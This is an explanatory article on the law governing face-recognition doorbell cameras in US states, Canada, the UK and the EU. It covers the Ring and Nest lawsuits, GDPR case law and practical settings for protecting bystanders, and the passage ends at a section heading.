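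Other courts don't have to follow her ruling, and an Illinois appeals court had earlier sided with Apple. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), it held that Apple did not possess or collect the Face ID data stored on users' own phones. Together, the two decisions suggest that where and how a home camera's face data is stored matters a great deal. Ring's servers hold the faceprints and can read them, so Ring would struggle to argue that only the owner has them. Apple Home keeps face images in iCloud with end-to-end encryption, which looks more like the part of *Doe* that Apple lost. Newer Nest cameras keep face data in their own memory, and their legal position is the least certain.

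The Illinois act may apply to camera owners as well as companies, because its definition of a private entity includes "any individual" and it has no exception for households. Someone in Chicago who runs Frigate, a free program that recognises faces on the user's computer, could in principle have to notify visitors and get their written consent, just as Ring would.

### Texas and Portland

In Texas, nobody may capture a person's face geometry for a commercial purpose without first informing them and getting their consent. The owner of a family home has no obvious commercial purpose, so the legal risk falls mainly on the manufacturer. Only the state's attorney general can sue under this law, for up to $25,000 per violation, but a visitor who objects to a doorbell camera can complain to that office.

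Portland's ordinance bans private parties, including businesses, from using face recognition in "places of public accommodation", such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The city code's definition of that term excludes private residences, so the ban appears not to cover a doorbell on an ordinary Portland house, though it does cover the same model at a café.

Ring seems to go further than the ordinance requires by switching Familiar Faces off throughout the city. The only explanation it gives for any of the exclusions is that they are "due to specific legislation". The company may not want to rely on owners to say truthfully whether a camera is on a house or a business, and an address doesn't always show which it is. A hairdresser, for example, may see customers in her front room.

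### Washington and the opt-in states

Washington State has two laws that bear on faceprints. The 2017 law restricts companies from enrolling biometric identifiers in a database for a commercial purpose, but it excludes data generated from photographs and video, which includes every faceprint a doorbell makes. It also exempts security purposes, though that exemption might not fully cover Ring, because Ring also promotes Familiar Faces as a convenience. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and EFF noted in 2025 that the state had never done so.

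The 2023 law, the My Health My Data Act, is much stronger. Its definition of health data includes biometric data, and individuals can sue. But the act doesn't protect people "acting in an employment context", so a visiting neighbour has a better claim than a courier making a delivery. People who sue also have to show an injury to their business or property, and a face scan on a doorstep doesn't usually cost a bystander any money.

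EFF counted at least 16 other states with general privacy laws, which often require companies to get opt-in consent before collecting sensitive data, which typically includes biometrics. These laws place the duty on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. In Colorado, a company that makes those decisions jointly with others must also get consent. This matters for doorbells because Ring and the owner can fairly be described as making those decisions together. In Maryland, according to EFF, such companies essentially may not collect biometric data from bystanders.

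On that reading, Ring should have as much reason to turn recognition off in Maryland as in Texas, but its help page doesn't exclude Maryland. Only state regulators can enforce many of these laws, and EFF complains that the laws also have many loopholes. EFF has urged regulators to investigate Ring and test the laws.

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act requires consent for sensitive data and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but it has loopholes. It doesn't protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, which again leaves out couriers at work. Like Washington's 2017 law, it also excludes data generated from photographs and video. Read literally, that would exempt nearly all face recognition, since the software has to start from a picture. A court might hesitate to read the exclusion so broadly, but Amazon could argue for that reading.

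### Quebec and the rest of Canada

Quebec's law on information technology requires a person's express consent before anyone confirms their identity with a recorded biometric measurement. An organisation using such a system must also report it to the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, and report any new biometric database at least 60 days before using it. It isn't clear how this would work for doorbells, because each household's face library might count as a separate database, and every owner who switched on face recognition would then create another one to report. Ring and Blink avoid the problem by not offering the feature in Quebec.

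Elsewhere in Canada, the federal private-sector privacy law generally requires businesses to get meaningful consent, and some provinces have similar laws. The federal law exempts people who collect information only for personal or domestic purposes, so a homeowner in Ontario is unlikely to break it by naming a visitor. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the visitor's face as part of a paid service.

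### Why makers switch the feature off in different places

Manufacturers interpret the same laws quite differently. *Friendly Faces Troubleshooting*, a help page from the budget camera maker Wyze, has the longest list of restrictions.

| Place | Ring | Google Nest | Alarm.com | Wyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Texas | Off | Available | Off | Limited |
| Portland, Oregon | Off | Available | Off | Limited, as in all of Oregon |
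| Quebec | Off | Available | Not offered in Canada | Limited |
| Washington state | Available | Available | Available | Limited |
| Virginia | Available | Available | Available | Limited |

Wyze also limits the feature in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and New York City, though the page doesn't explain what "limited" means for the owner. If Wyze is right to be careful in Washington and Virginia, Ring and Google are taking more risk there.

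The four companies agree only on Illinois, most likely because private individuals can sue there. Penalties in Texas could in theory be larger, since violations involving 100,000 visitors would come to $2.5 billion at $25,000 each. But one official decides whether to bring that case, while any of those visitors could sue in Illinois. This explanation is incomplete because Washington's 2023 law also lets people sue, although a bystander would find it harder to win there.

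Where a system stores faceprints may explain some of the remaining differences. Google can argue that newer Nest cameras keep face data in the owner's house. Ring can't make that argument, and Google can't make it for older Nest models, which send face data to the cloud.

Owners can't tell whether face recognition is lawful in their state from whether a company offers it there. Google, for example, says it disabled familiar face detection in Illinois "as a precaution". Help pages can also describe the law inaccurately. Alarm.com's *Familiar Face Analytics* lists Illinois and Texas among places that "prohibit the capture and storage of biometric data", but both states allow it with consent.

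### *Wise v. Ring* and the Texas settlement

Well before Familiar Faces existed, Michelle Wise sued Ring under the Illinois act on behalf of people without Ring cameras who said the cameras had recorded their faces. According to *Alarm Bells Ring*, a blog post by the law firm Miller Shah, she relied on sections 15(a) and 15(b), which require a published retention policy and consent.

A Ring spokesperson denied that any of the company's products or services had face recognition, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells*. Ring's lawyers also argued that Wise could never identify the people she wanted to represent, because there was no way to know whose faces the cameras had captured.

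On 3 August 2022 Judge John Coughenour, in Seattle, refused to dismiss the case because he couldn't yet tell whether Ring had the capacity to identify specific individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras* (2022). He let Wise continue but did not find that Ring had broken the law.

The same question could arise over the unnamed profiles that Ring now stores. A company might argue that a faceprint labelled only "New Face" identifies nobody. The answer would be that the software can recognise that person on every later visit, and that the owner can add a name at any time. Ring also can't repeat its 2022 statement that it has no face recognition, at least in places where it offers Familiar Faces.

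The state of Texas sued Google, which agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims that included one about its Nest cameras. In a passage quoted by EFF, the state alleged that the cameras indiscriminately measured the faces of everyone in view, "including non-users". Bystanders now make a very similar complaint about doorbells.

The figure is still a poor guide to what recognition on a Nest camera might cost Google. The settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing and set no separate amount for the cameras, and no court ruled on whether the cameras broke Texas law. Google's list of excluded places still contains only Illinois. Facebook and its parent company also settled claims over face recognition in photographs, for $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas.

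### The 2026 cases against Amazon and Google

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in the federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. His complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), makes the unproven allegations that Ring collected his faceprint through Familiar Faces when he visited the homes of friends and relatives, and still has it. He proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature had collected, with a separate group for Virginia.

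Virginia has no equivalent of the Illinois act, so Sigwalt relied on more general laws. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* lists six claims: consumer protection, a Virginia statute against using someone's picture for trade without written consent, the state's Computer Crimes Act, negligence, unjust enrichment, and intrusion upon seclusion, the American legal term for prying into someone's private affairs. Sigwalt made no claim under Washington's biometric laws, although the case is in Seattle.

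Parts of the complaint are weaker than the rest. Sigwalt says he lost money because face data is worth $20 to $134 per person. That figure comes from two technology companies' web pages, and the complaint links it to savings and fraud prevention, not to what anyone would pay for one visitor's faceprint. He also doubts Ring's retention limits because recognition can resume with the old profiles after an owner resubscribes. But that is consistent with Ring's 180-day limit, which applies with or without a subscription.

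His point about location is stronger. Ring already switches the feature off in Illinois, Texas and Portland, so it evidently can protect bystanders based on a camera's location and has chosen not to elsewhere. That may persuade a legislator more than a judge, who has to decide what Virginia law required.

The case now has a different name. Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, lists the same case number as *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC* and says the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint. An amended complaint normally replaces the original, so the claims and the facts behind them may have changed since June.

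Google's cases began four weeks after Sigwalt's. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, lists three in the federal court for northern California:

| Case | Filed in 2026 | Who sued |
|---|---|---|
| *Fennessy v. Google* | 29 June | Eight Virginia residents |
| *Trevino v. Google* | 1 July | A resident of Glendale, California |
| *Miller v. Google* | 17 July | A California resident |

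Judge Edward Davila combined them on 4 September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs had until 19 October to file a single new complaint, and SmarterArticles gives 1 December as the date for Google's response. As of early November, no court had certified a class or found Amazon or Google liable in any of these cases.

The plaintiffs in *Fennessy* say they pass houses with Nest cameras but have never bought a Nest product or agreed to Google's terms. Barbara Trevino, who walks past such houses in her neighbourhood, relies on intrusion upon seclusion and the right to privacy in California's constitution. The allegations in *Miller* include that Google scans children and does not disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. Google's help page gives no time limit for keeping these faces, but whether that breaks any law is for the court to decide.

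At least one more suit, *Morgan v. Google*, is not among the three that Levine lists as combined. Virginia residents filed it on 9 July with eight claims, according to Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026), a law firm's note. According to Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data*, the plaintiffs in another of the suits say the intrusion "goes beyond scanning faces". Nest cameras can also use body size and clothing colour to recognise someone, and it is far from clear that biometric laws cover a description of someone's clothing.

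According to SmarterArticles, CNET reported that the companies generally say they protect the data and that it stays on the device. Ring does not keep the data on the device, and only some Nest models do. Even where the data does stay on the device, that addresses only security and storage, while the plaintiffs object to the measurement of faces itself.

### Amazon's motion to dismiss

In September 2026 Amazon and Ring asked the court in Seattle to dismiss the case. According to Kimery, they argue mainly that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that the plaintiffs can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise.

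The argument about the plaintiffs' own faces is serious. People who bring a class action in federal court have to show that the defendant harmed them personally, not just that it probably harmed somebody. Familiar Faces is off by default and needs a subscription, so a visit to a house with a Ring doorbell doesn't prove that the software measured the visitor's face. If one Ring home in ten had the feature on, someone who got close to the doorbells of five Ring homes would have about a 41% chance of having their face measured at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). With 20 homes, the chance would be about 88%. A class of millions would include people whose faces Ring had measured, but the named plaintiffs might not be among them.

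The plaintiffs can reply that Amazon is relying on secrecy it created. The eight people in *Fennessy* make the same argument about Nest cameras, saying that Google built its system so that bystanders can hardly find out which devices scanned them. Amazon could search Ring's records, and an owner could look in the home's library, but a passer-by can do neither. If a court always required that proof at the start, a company could avoid these cases by never notifying anyone.

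Sigwalt's own case may not need such a broad answer. He says he visited friends and relatives, who could open the Ring app and check whether his face is in the library. His original complaint doesn't identify any of the homes or give dates. If his profile hasn't expired, a screenshot of it from one friend's app would be much better evidence than the complaint's general description.

An earlier ruling would help the plaintiffs if they can show that Ring measured their faces. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states held that making a face template without consent harms a person's concrete privacy interests. The courts in Seattle and northern California have to follow that court's decisions. However, *Patel* was about the Illinois act, and its plaintiffs had uploaded photographs to Facebook, so they could more easily show that the software had analyzed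 their faces.

Amazon's argument about lawmakers is probably strongest in Virginia, which passed a law requiring consent for biometric data but let only the attorney general enforce it. Sigwalt argued that a breach of the data law is also a breach of the consumer protection law, under which individuals can sue. However, the data law rules out its use as the basis for private lawsuits under other laws. The consumer protection law also mainly concerns transactions between buyers and suppliers, and Sigwalt bought nothing from Ring.

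His other claims also face difficulties. Virginia's Supreme Court indicated in *WJLA-TV v. Levin* (2002) that the state doesn't recognise a general claim for intrusion upon seclusion. The Computer Crimes Act applies to someone who "examines" another person's identifying information without authority, which, as Sigwalt quotes it, means reviewing the information after learning that one has no right to see it. A court would have to decide whether software that compares two lists of numbers "examines" information in this sense.

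Legislatures write general laws partly because they can't list every new practice in advance. If someone at a gate used a device to measure and record every visitor's face, few people would think it lawful merely because no statute mentioned the device. Recording Law's *Amazon Ring Sued Over "Familiar Faces" Facial Recognition (2026)* (2026) describes using consumer and computer laws as a common approach in states without a biometric statute. The California plaintiffs have a stronger legal basis here because the state recognises both claims for intrusion and a constitutional right to privacy that people can enforce against companies. They will still have to show that measuring a face in a public street is a serious invasion of privacy, even though anyone may look at it.

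### Senator Markey's letters

The plaintiffs have taken part of their case from a member of Congress. On 31 October 2025 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to Amazon asking it to abandon Familiar Faces before its launch. He also noted in the letter that Amazon had earlier refused to stop Ring cameras from recording sound by default. Sigwalt's complaint quotes Markey's view that an owner's choice to switch the feature on does nothing for the people it scans.

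Amazon launched the feature in December anyway. It told Markey that bystanders should ask each owner for deletion. According to Biometric Update, its reason was that owners are "best positioned to identify and manage specific videos". That is reasonable for videos, since Ring's staff shouldn't be watching them to find a particular courier, but less so for faceprints, which software can search without anyone watching the footage.

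In February 2026 Markey wrote again, objecting that Amazon gave bystanders no way to consent and that owners could keep face scans indefinitely. He urged the company to discontinue the feature immediately. Ring's 180-day limit only partly answers the objection about keeping scans. A senator's letter can't compel a company to change a product, and Ring's help page still lists Familiar Faces as available in the United States and Canada, apart from the excluded places. Markey's letters have been more useful as a way to gather evidence, because they got Amazon to put its position on consent in writing.

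### The same doorbell in Chicago, Seattle and Richmond

Suppose three sisters each have the same model of Ring doorbell and the same subscription, one in Chicago, one in Seattle and one in Richmond, Virginia. All three live in family houses and want to know who is at the door. A courier and a neighbour visit each house.

| | Chicago | Seattle | Richmond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ring offer Familiar Faces? | No | Yes | Yes |
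| Does the doorbell make a faceprint? | No | Yes, if the owner turns the feature on | Yes, if the owner turns the feature on |
| Who would have to get consent? | Ring, and possibly the owner | Ring, under the 2023 law | Ring, if the data law covers faceprints from video |
| Can the neighbour sue under a biometric or data law? | Yes, if someone made a faceprint | Yes, but has to show an injury to business or property | No |
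| Can the courier? | Yes, if someone made a faceprint | Probably not | No |

In Chicago, the doorbell sends "Person at Front Door" for both visitors. It makes no faceprint, so the sister there doesn't need to ask them to sign anything. Replacing it with a Nest doorbell wouldn't get her named alerts, because Google doesn't offer them in Illinois either. Apple's guide for its Home app lists no excluded places, so she might be able to turn on recognition with one of the new LG doorbells. She should be wary of doing so, because the Illinois act applies to individuals as well as companies, and the fact that Apple offers the feature wouldn't protect her from a visitor's claim.

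The sister in Seattle can switch the feature on in a minute, after a reminder that the law may require consent. The 2023 law is aimed at businesses, so a visitor would be more likely to sue Ring than her. The neighbour could sue but would need evidence of an injury. The courier may have no claim under that law, having been at work. Either could write to the attorney general. To be safer, the sister can ask the neighbour before adding a name, but she has no practical way to ask a courier she has never met.

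In Richmond, neither visitor can sue under the data protection law, so both would have to rely on claims like Sigwalt's. The neighbour could answer Amazon's objection about proof more easily than most bystanders, because she knows which house she visited and can ask to see the library. If her face is there, she can ask the sister to delete it and turn recognition off, which would be quicker than a lawsuit. The courier could ask too, but she would first have to find out that the doorbell recognises faces.

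## Checking the law in the United Kingdom and the European Union

In the United Kingdom and the European Union, an owner's duties depend first on whether the camera records anything beyond the owner's property. The main law in both places is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. It applies to pictures and sound recordings of identifiable people, but exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity".

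In its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the example of a fenced garden that only the owner's family regularly enters. The EDPB considers filming this garden exempt as long as the camera doesn't cover any part of a public space or a neighbour's land.

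The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also considers whether a camera records beyond its owner's property. Under the ICO's *Home CCTV systems*, data protection law applies if a camera captures someone else's property, a public area or a communal space, such as the hallway in a block of flats. The law also covers sound, so an owner whose camera films only as far as the gate may still fall under it if the camera records conversations on the pavement.

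### The household exemption and the Ryneš case

The boundary test comes from a Czech case. Unknown people had attacked František Ryneš and his family several times and broken the windows of their house. He put up a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. One night in October 2007 someone broke another window with a catapult, and the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them complained to the Czech data protection office, which fined Ryneš, partly because he had recorded the man on a public footpath without consent.

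Ryneš appealed, and the Czech court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the household exemption covered him. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), sets out the reasoning. A picture of a person is personal data because it can identify them, and recording and storing it counts as automatic processing. Courts must read the household exemption narrowly. A camera that covers a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting, so using it isn't a purely household activity.

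The court did not rule that Ryneš's camera was illegal. It told the Czech judges to consider his interest in protecting his family and home, and noted that the law doesn't always require consent. The case was about an older EU directive, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

Eight EU governments made submissions in the case. Woods (2014) wrote in *Bringing data protection home* that the judgment could also affect other recording devices that private individuals use in public. *ICO guidance on domestic CCTV*, a post on the British blog Information Rights and Wrongs, calls the decision outdated and "somewhat silly", because the exemption depends on the purpose of the processing and doesn't mention where a camera points. That is a fair reading of the wording, and it would exempt many people who film the pavement only to protect their homes. But the ICO still uses the boundary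 test, so an owner would be unwise to rely on this argument.

The law is less clear when a camera covers only the owner's land but records visitors there. For cameras inside private premises, the EDPB considers whether the owner has a personal relationship with the people recorded, whether the scale of the filming suggests a professional activity, and how badly the filming could affect those people. An owner whose indoor camera recognises a visiting sister has a good case for the exemption. The case is weaker if a camera on a long private drive makes a faceprint of every courier, because the owner has no personal relationship with them.

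### Legal grounds for ordinary video

If the camera's use falls outside the exemption, the owner is the controller of the data and has duties to the people recorded. The ICO expects these owners to have a clear reason for the camera, record no more than they need, tell people about it and delete footage regularly. They must usually answer a request for a copy of the footage within a month.

A controller also needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. For home cameras this is usually "legitimate interests", which means the controller must have a genuine interest, need the recording to serve it, and balance that interest against the interests of the people recorded so that they are not unfairly harmed. The EDPB says the danger must be real and present. Incidents at neighbouring properties can be enough to show this, but national crime figures are not. The EDPB also expects owners to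 consider less intrusive measures, such as better locks or lighting, before installing a camera.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is less strict. It gives the example of a camera that deters burglars and records a small part of the street, and whose owner looks at the recordings only after a crime. The owner's interests probably outweigh the intrusion in that case, and the ICO says that home CCTV rarely requires consent.

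Britain has since changed its law. According to the ICO's *Video surveillance (including guidance for organisations using CCTV)*, the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now all in force. The act created a ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime and doesn't require the balancing test, though the recording must still be necessary. The ICO is reviewing its home CCTV guidance because of the act, so the advice on balancing may change.

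### Why faceprints need a stronger justification

The home guidance, as it stood in August 2026, didn't mention face recognition, so an owner who reads that home CCTV rarely requires consent could easily assume that this includes recognition. The ICO's *Smart doorbells (commercial use)*, which is for businesses, says that a doorbell designed to identify people by their faces is likely to process "special category data". Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and the controller also needs an Article 6 ground.

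According to the EDPB, video of a face becomes special category data when software measures a physical characteristic to identify someone uniquely. Ordinary video is not special category data, even if a viewer recognises the person. A faceprint is, and an unnamed profile probably is too, because the EDPB treats detecting a returning person as unique identification, even if nobody knows the person's name.

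| Article 9 exception | Could the owner of a doorbell use it? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | For people who agreed beforehand, but the camera also measures everyone else |
| Protecting someone's life | Only in an emergency, and only if the person measured cannot consent |
| The person has made the data public | No; the EDPB says that walking into view of a camera doesn't count |
| Legal claims | Possibly in a particular dispute, but not for routine alerts |
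| Substantial public interest, including preventing crime under UK law | Very difficult, because the recognition must be necessary and asking for consent must defeat its purpose |

That usually leaves explicit consent, which the owner must obtain before the camera measures a visitor's face. The visitor must know what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse, and the owner must be able to prove that the visitor agreed. A sign at the gate can inform a courier, but the EDPB says that entering a marked area isn't consent in itself. A nanny's signed consent may not be valid either, since employees can seldom freely refuse their employer.

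One of the EDPB's examples closely resembles a face-recognition doorbell. A hotel uses cameras to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have all agreed to this, but the system is still unlawful unless every other guest whose face it measures has also agreed. In another example, a shop needs strangers' consent even if it deletes their faceprints as quickly as possible. Ring's 30-day limit for unnamed faces would therefore not remove the need for consent, and neither would deleting the faceprints within a second.

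The EDPB does describe a lawful way to use recognition at an entrance. The visitor starts the process, for instance by pressing a button, and anyone who prefers not to can use a key or badge instead. A home camera would need a separate button for recognition, because a courier who presses the doorbell wants someone to answer the door. The camera would also have to wait until someone pressed that separate button before measuring any faces. The recognition systems that Ring and Blink sell don't work this way.

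The EDPB's guidelines don't bind courts, and most of their examples involve businesses. A judge might be more lenient with a household, but Article 9 contains no easier test for owners who fall outside the household exemption.

### *Fairhurst v Woodard*

The best-known British case about doorbell cameras began as a quarrel between two neighbours in Thame, Oxfordshire, Mary Fairhurst and Jon Woodard. In the spring of 2018, Woodard showed Fairhurst how a camera on his shed sent alerts to his smartwatch. He told her that it covered only his parking spaces.

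In April 2019 thieves stole the camera while, Woodard believed, trying to take his car. He put a replacement on the shed and another camera on the end wall of the house between his and Fairhurst's, overlooking a shared driveway. When Fairhurst objected to the second one, he told her it was a dummy. Her friend Ruggero Franich went out with a torch to look at it, and Woodard soon phoned to say that a neighbour had panicked about a strange man. In the county court judgment, *Fairhurst v Woodard*, Clarke (2021) found that the neighbour story was a lie and that the "dummy" camera had alerted him.

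The next morning Woodard sent Fairhurst two pictures of her beside his car, saying they showed suspicious behaviour that he had reported to the police. The judge found that he had recognised her and had not reported her. During a phone call later that day, he threatened to install more cameras, including hidden ones. Fairhurst left home that night and had not moved back by the trial two years later.

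The judge reached different conclusions about each camera:

| Camera | What it covered | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring doorbell | Woodard's front step and the pavement outside his house and the one next door | Justified | Unlawful |
| Ring camera on the shed | His parking spaces and, at times, part of hers | Unfair, because he misled her about the view | Unlawful |
| Ring camera over the driveway | Her side gate, part of her garden and her parking spaces, but none of his property | Unlawful | Unlawful |
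| Nest camera on the windowsill | The pavement | No evidence that it recorded her | No finding |

The doorbell's video was justified because the camera would normally record Fairhurst only in passing, and Woodard's interest in protecting his home outweighed that intrusion. For the driveway camera, the judge asked whether Woodard could have achieved the same aim less intrusively. He could have used a camera that closely covered only his own cars. Woodard said he couldn't afford one but offered no evidence, and the judge noted that he owned a high-performance Audi.

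Sound was a bigger problem than video. A solicitor who gave evidence for Fairhurst counted aloud while walking away from similar Ring devices at his own house. The doorbell could reliably pick up his voice from about 21 metres and the other camera from about 16 metres. The judge acknowledged that these tests were rough, but they were the best evidence she had. She found that the microphones picked up sound from well beyond the range of the video and could record people who didn't know the camera was there. Recording sound at that distance wasn't necessary to prevent crime, and owners of these models couldn't switch the sound off until an update in 2020.

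Fairhurst also won her claim for harassment, mainly because of Woodard's lies, threats and aggressive behaviour. Her nuisance claim failed because the judge had to follow a Court of Appeal decision that overlooking a neighbour's property couldn't be a nuisance, and she thought the driveway camera's light was only an irritation. The Supreme Court overturned the Court of Appeal's decision in 2023 and held that severe visual intrusion can be a nuisance, so a similar claim might have a better chance now.

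Press coverage made the judgment sound broader than it was. The Law Gazette urged caution about a Daily Mail report that Fairhurst could receive more than £100,000 and that the case might set a precedent for over 100,000 doorbell owners. The judge had left damages to a later hearing. The Law Gazette's summary also wrongly listed nuisance among the successful claims.

County court rulings don't bind other courts, as the Gazette, a local newspaper, noted. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* says the case set an important precedent, which is wrong if the paper means a legal precedent. Preston (2021), in *Case Law*, more modestly called the case a note of caution for people installing cameras.

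None of the cameras used face recognition, and the judge considered only the balance of interests under Article 6, so her finding about the doorbell's video doesn't show that face recognition would be lawful. Recognition would also be hard to defend as a security measure under her test of necessity, because person detection can warn an owner that someone is at the door without making a faceprint.

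### Regulators and penalties

A regulator can fine a private owner even when the recording helped solve a crime, as happened in the Ryneš case. Spain's regulator has also fined individuals whose cameras filmed the street or a neighbour's home. In Britain, a neighbour's lawsuit may be a greater risk to an owner than a fine, because a court can award compensation for distress and order the owner to change or remove a camera.

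According to its guidance, the ICO in most cases can't or won't make an owner move a camera or delete recordings, and it won't help a neighbour take the owner to court. It concentrates on complaints with clear evidence of serious harm. The police are also unlikely to treat a camera as harassment unless the owner has done something else wrong, as Woodard had.

Delay can weaken a complaint further. The ICO says it is assigning complaints that need a closer look to case officers within 40 weeks (280 days). Ring stores video for at most 180 days, so the disputed recording may be deleted before anyone at the ICO examines the complaint. A neighbour who wants the footage should ask the owner for a copy straight away.

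The ICO does not appear to have commented publicly on Familiar Faces since it reached the UK in April 2026. Amazon's British announcement repeated its reminder about visitors' explicit consent, "as might be required by applicable laws". Under the ICO's and EDPB's reading of the law, "might" is too weak for most British doorbells that face a pavement. The government updated its *Guidance on the use of domestic CCTV* (2015) throughout on 21 May 2026, so older copies are out of date.

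Ring also offers the feature in six EU countries, where the GDPR and the Ryneš ruling apply. As in the United States, the feature's availability doesn't prove that using it is lawful.

### Is Ring only a processor?

Ring's position is that a camera's owner is responsible if creating a courier's faceprint breaks the law. According to *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, the company's European terms make the owner the data controller and Ring only a "processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions. Under those terms, each household would have to justify measuring the courier's face.

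A contract can't settle this by itself, because the GDPR looks at who actually determines the purposes and means of the processing, "alone or jointly with others". With Familiar Faces, the decisions are split:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to use recognition, and on which cameras | The owner |
| Whom to name or mute, and when to delete a profile | The owner |
| Whether the system measures and saves strangers once recognition is on | Ring |
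| How similar two faces must be for a match | Ring |
| Whether the comparison happens on the camera or in the cloud | Ring |
| How long an unnamed profile lasts, and how many profiles fit in the library | Ring |

A processor may choose technical details, such as which software to use. But the EDPB says in separate guidelines on these roles that only a controller should decide the "essential means", which include whose data to process and for how long. Ring makes both of these decisions about strangers' data.

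Ring can answer that every cloud company sells a standard service, and that customers make the decision when they accept its features. The EDPB agrees that offering a standard service doesn't automatically make a processor a controller. Ring has also stressed that owners can delete any profile at any time. This defence is fairly strong for a sister whom the owner has chosen to name, but much weaker for a canvasser whose profile Ring's software created and the owner may never have looked at.

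*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* describes owners as "amateur" controllers and says that they may in practice share that role with the company. The judge in *Fairhurst v Woodard* treated Woodard as a controller, but the case doesn't help to decide whether owners share the role, because Amazon, which stored his recordings, was not a party.

Suppose a court decides that the household exemption covers the owner of a camera that sees only a private drive. If Ring were merely a processor, as it argues, a courier filmed there would have no controller to complain to. But the GDPR's introductory text says that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so the owner's exemption doesn't extend to Ring.

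If Ring and the owner were joint controllers, the courier could exercise her rights against either, so she could write to Ring once instead of asking 75 households. But to find her faceprints, Ring might need a picture of her face and a tool for searching every household's library, which is the kind of search Ring's critics fear most. Ring could avoid this by not storing strangers' faceprints, though it would still need a legal basis for measuring their faces.

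The ICO also expects manufacturers to protect privacy. SCL's *ICO publishes guidance for smart device industry* lists five expectations, including protective default settings, collecting only what is strictly necessary, and consent that is as easy to withdraw as to give. Ring meets the first of these by leaving Familiar Faces off by default, but visitors cannot give or withdraw consent in the app.

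### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds almost no duties for a private household. Article 2(10) exempts individuals from the duties of AI users when they use a system for "a purely personal non-professional activity". This exemption resembles the GDPR's household exemption but may be broader because it emphasises "non-professional", so a household that films the pavement wouldn't necessarily lose it. A hairdresser who uses a doorbell to recognise customers at her home salon would have a weaker claim to the exemption. It doesn't affect anyone's duties under the GDPR.

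Manufacturers could have further duties under the EU's AI Act, which classes "remote biometric identification" as high-risk. The act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A doorbell that recognises a courier from three metres away arguably fits, although a manufacturer could reply that someone on a doorstep isn't at a distance. The act also bans systems that build face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of CCTV footage. A critic could try to apply this ban to automatic profiles of strangers, but it is doubtful whether saving faces from a household's own camera counts as scraping.

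If a doorbell counted as high-risk, its manufacturer would have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. European buyers would then get figures that Ring and Blink don't publish on their help pages.

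## Setting up the camera with bystanders in mind and answering their requests

Many settings in a camera's app change only what reaches the owner's phone, so an owner who wants to protect visitors and neighbours should start with the ones that change what the camera records and whose faces the software measures. The table lists the steps in a sensible order.

| Step | Cost in security | Does it stop new faceprints? |
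|---|---|---|
| 1. Use person detection alone, if that is enough | Little, but the owner loses names and the search by person | Yes, for everyone |
| 2. Aim the camera at the owner's own land | Less warning, and a car in the street may be out of view | Yes, for people no longer in view |
| 3. Mask neighbours' doors and windows | The recording won't show what happens there | Uncertain |
| 4. Turn off sound | No record of threats or breaking glass | No |
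| 5. Limit recognition to the cameras that need it | No names on the other cameras | Yes, on the other cameras |
| 6. Shorten video storage | Footage may be gone before the owner discovers a crime | No |
| 7. Put up a notice | None | Only if people turn back |
| 8. Ask people before naming them | None | No |
| 9. Delete unnamed profiles every week | The owner can't look up a stranger's earlier visits | No, but it removes existing ones |

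Activity zones and muted alerts are not in the table because they mainly reduce notifications.

### Person detection and the camera's aim

Person detection is enough for an owner who mainly wants to know that someone is at the door. Turning off recognition barely reduces security, since the software couldn't identify an unknown burglar. Anyone who turns it off should also delete the profiles already in the library.

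Google recommends keeping public pathways and neighbours' property out of the picture, using the hinge on a camera or the wedge behind a doorbell. The Irish and Dutch regulators both apply the GDPR but differ on how strictly owners must do this. In *Domestic CCTV* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission says a household's reasons for filming a street are unlikely to outweigh the rights of the people in it, and tells owners not to monitor a car parked on a public road. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is more lenient. In *My neighbor's camera films me walking down my street. Is that allowed?* (2025), it accepts some filming of the road where there is no other way, for example because the front door opens directly onto it or the owner wants to watch a scooter parked by the house.

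The Data Protection Commission also suggests a compromise, in which the doorbell shows the visitor clearly but leaves people in the street too blurred to identify. The Commission doesn't count such images of the street as personal data. This is harder to achieve with a 4K doorbell than with an older, less sharp one.

### Whether masks and zones stop recognition

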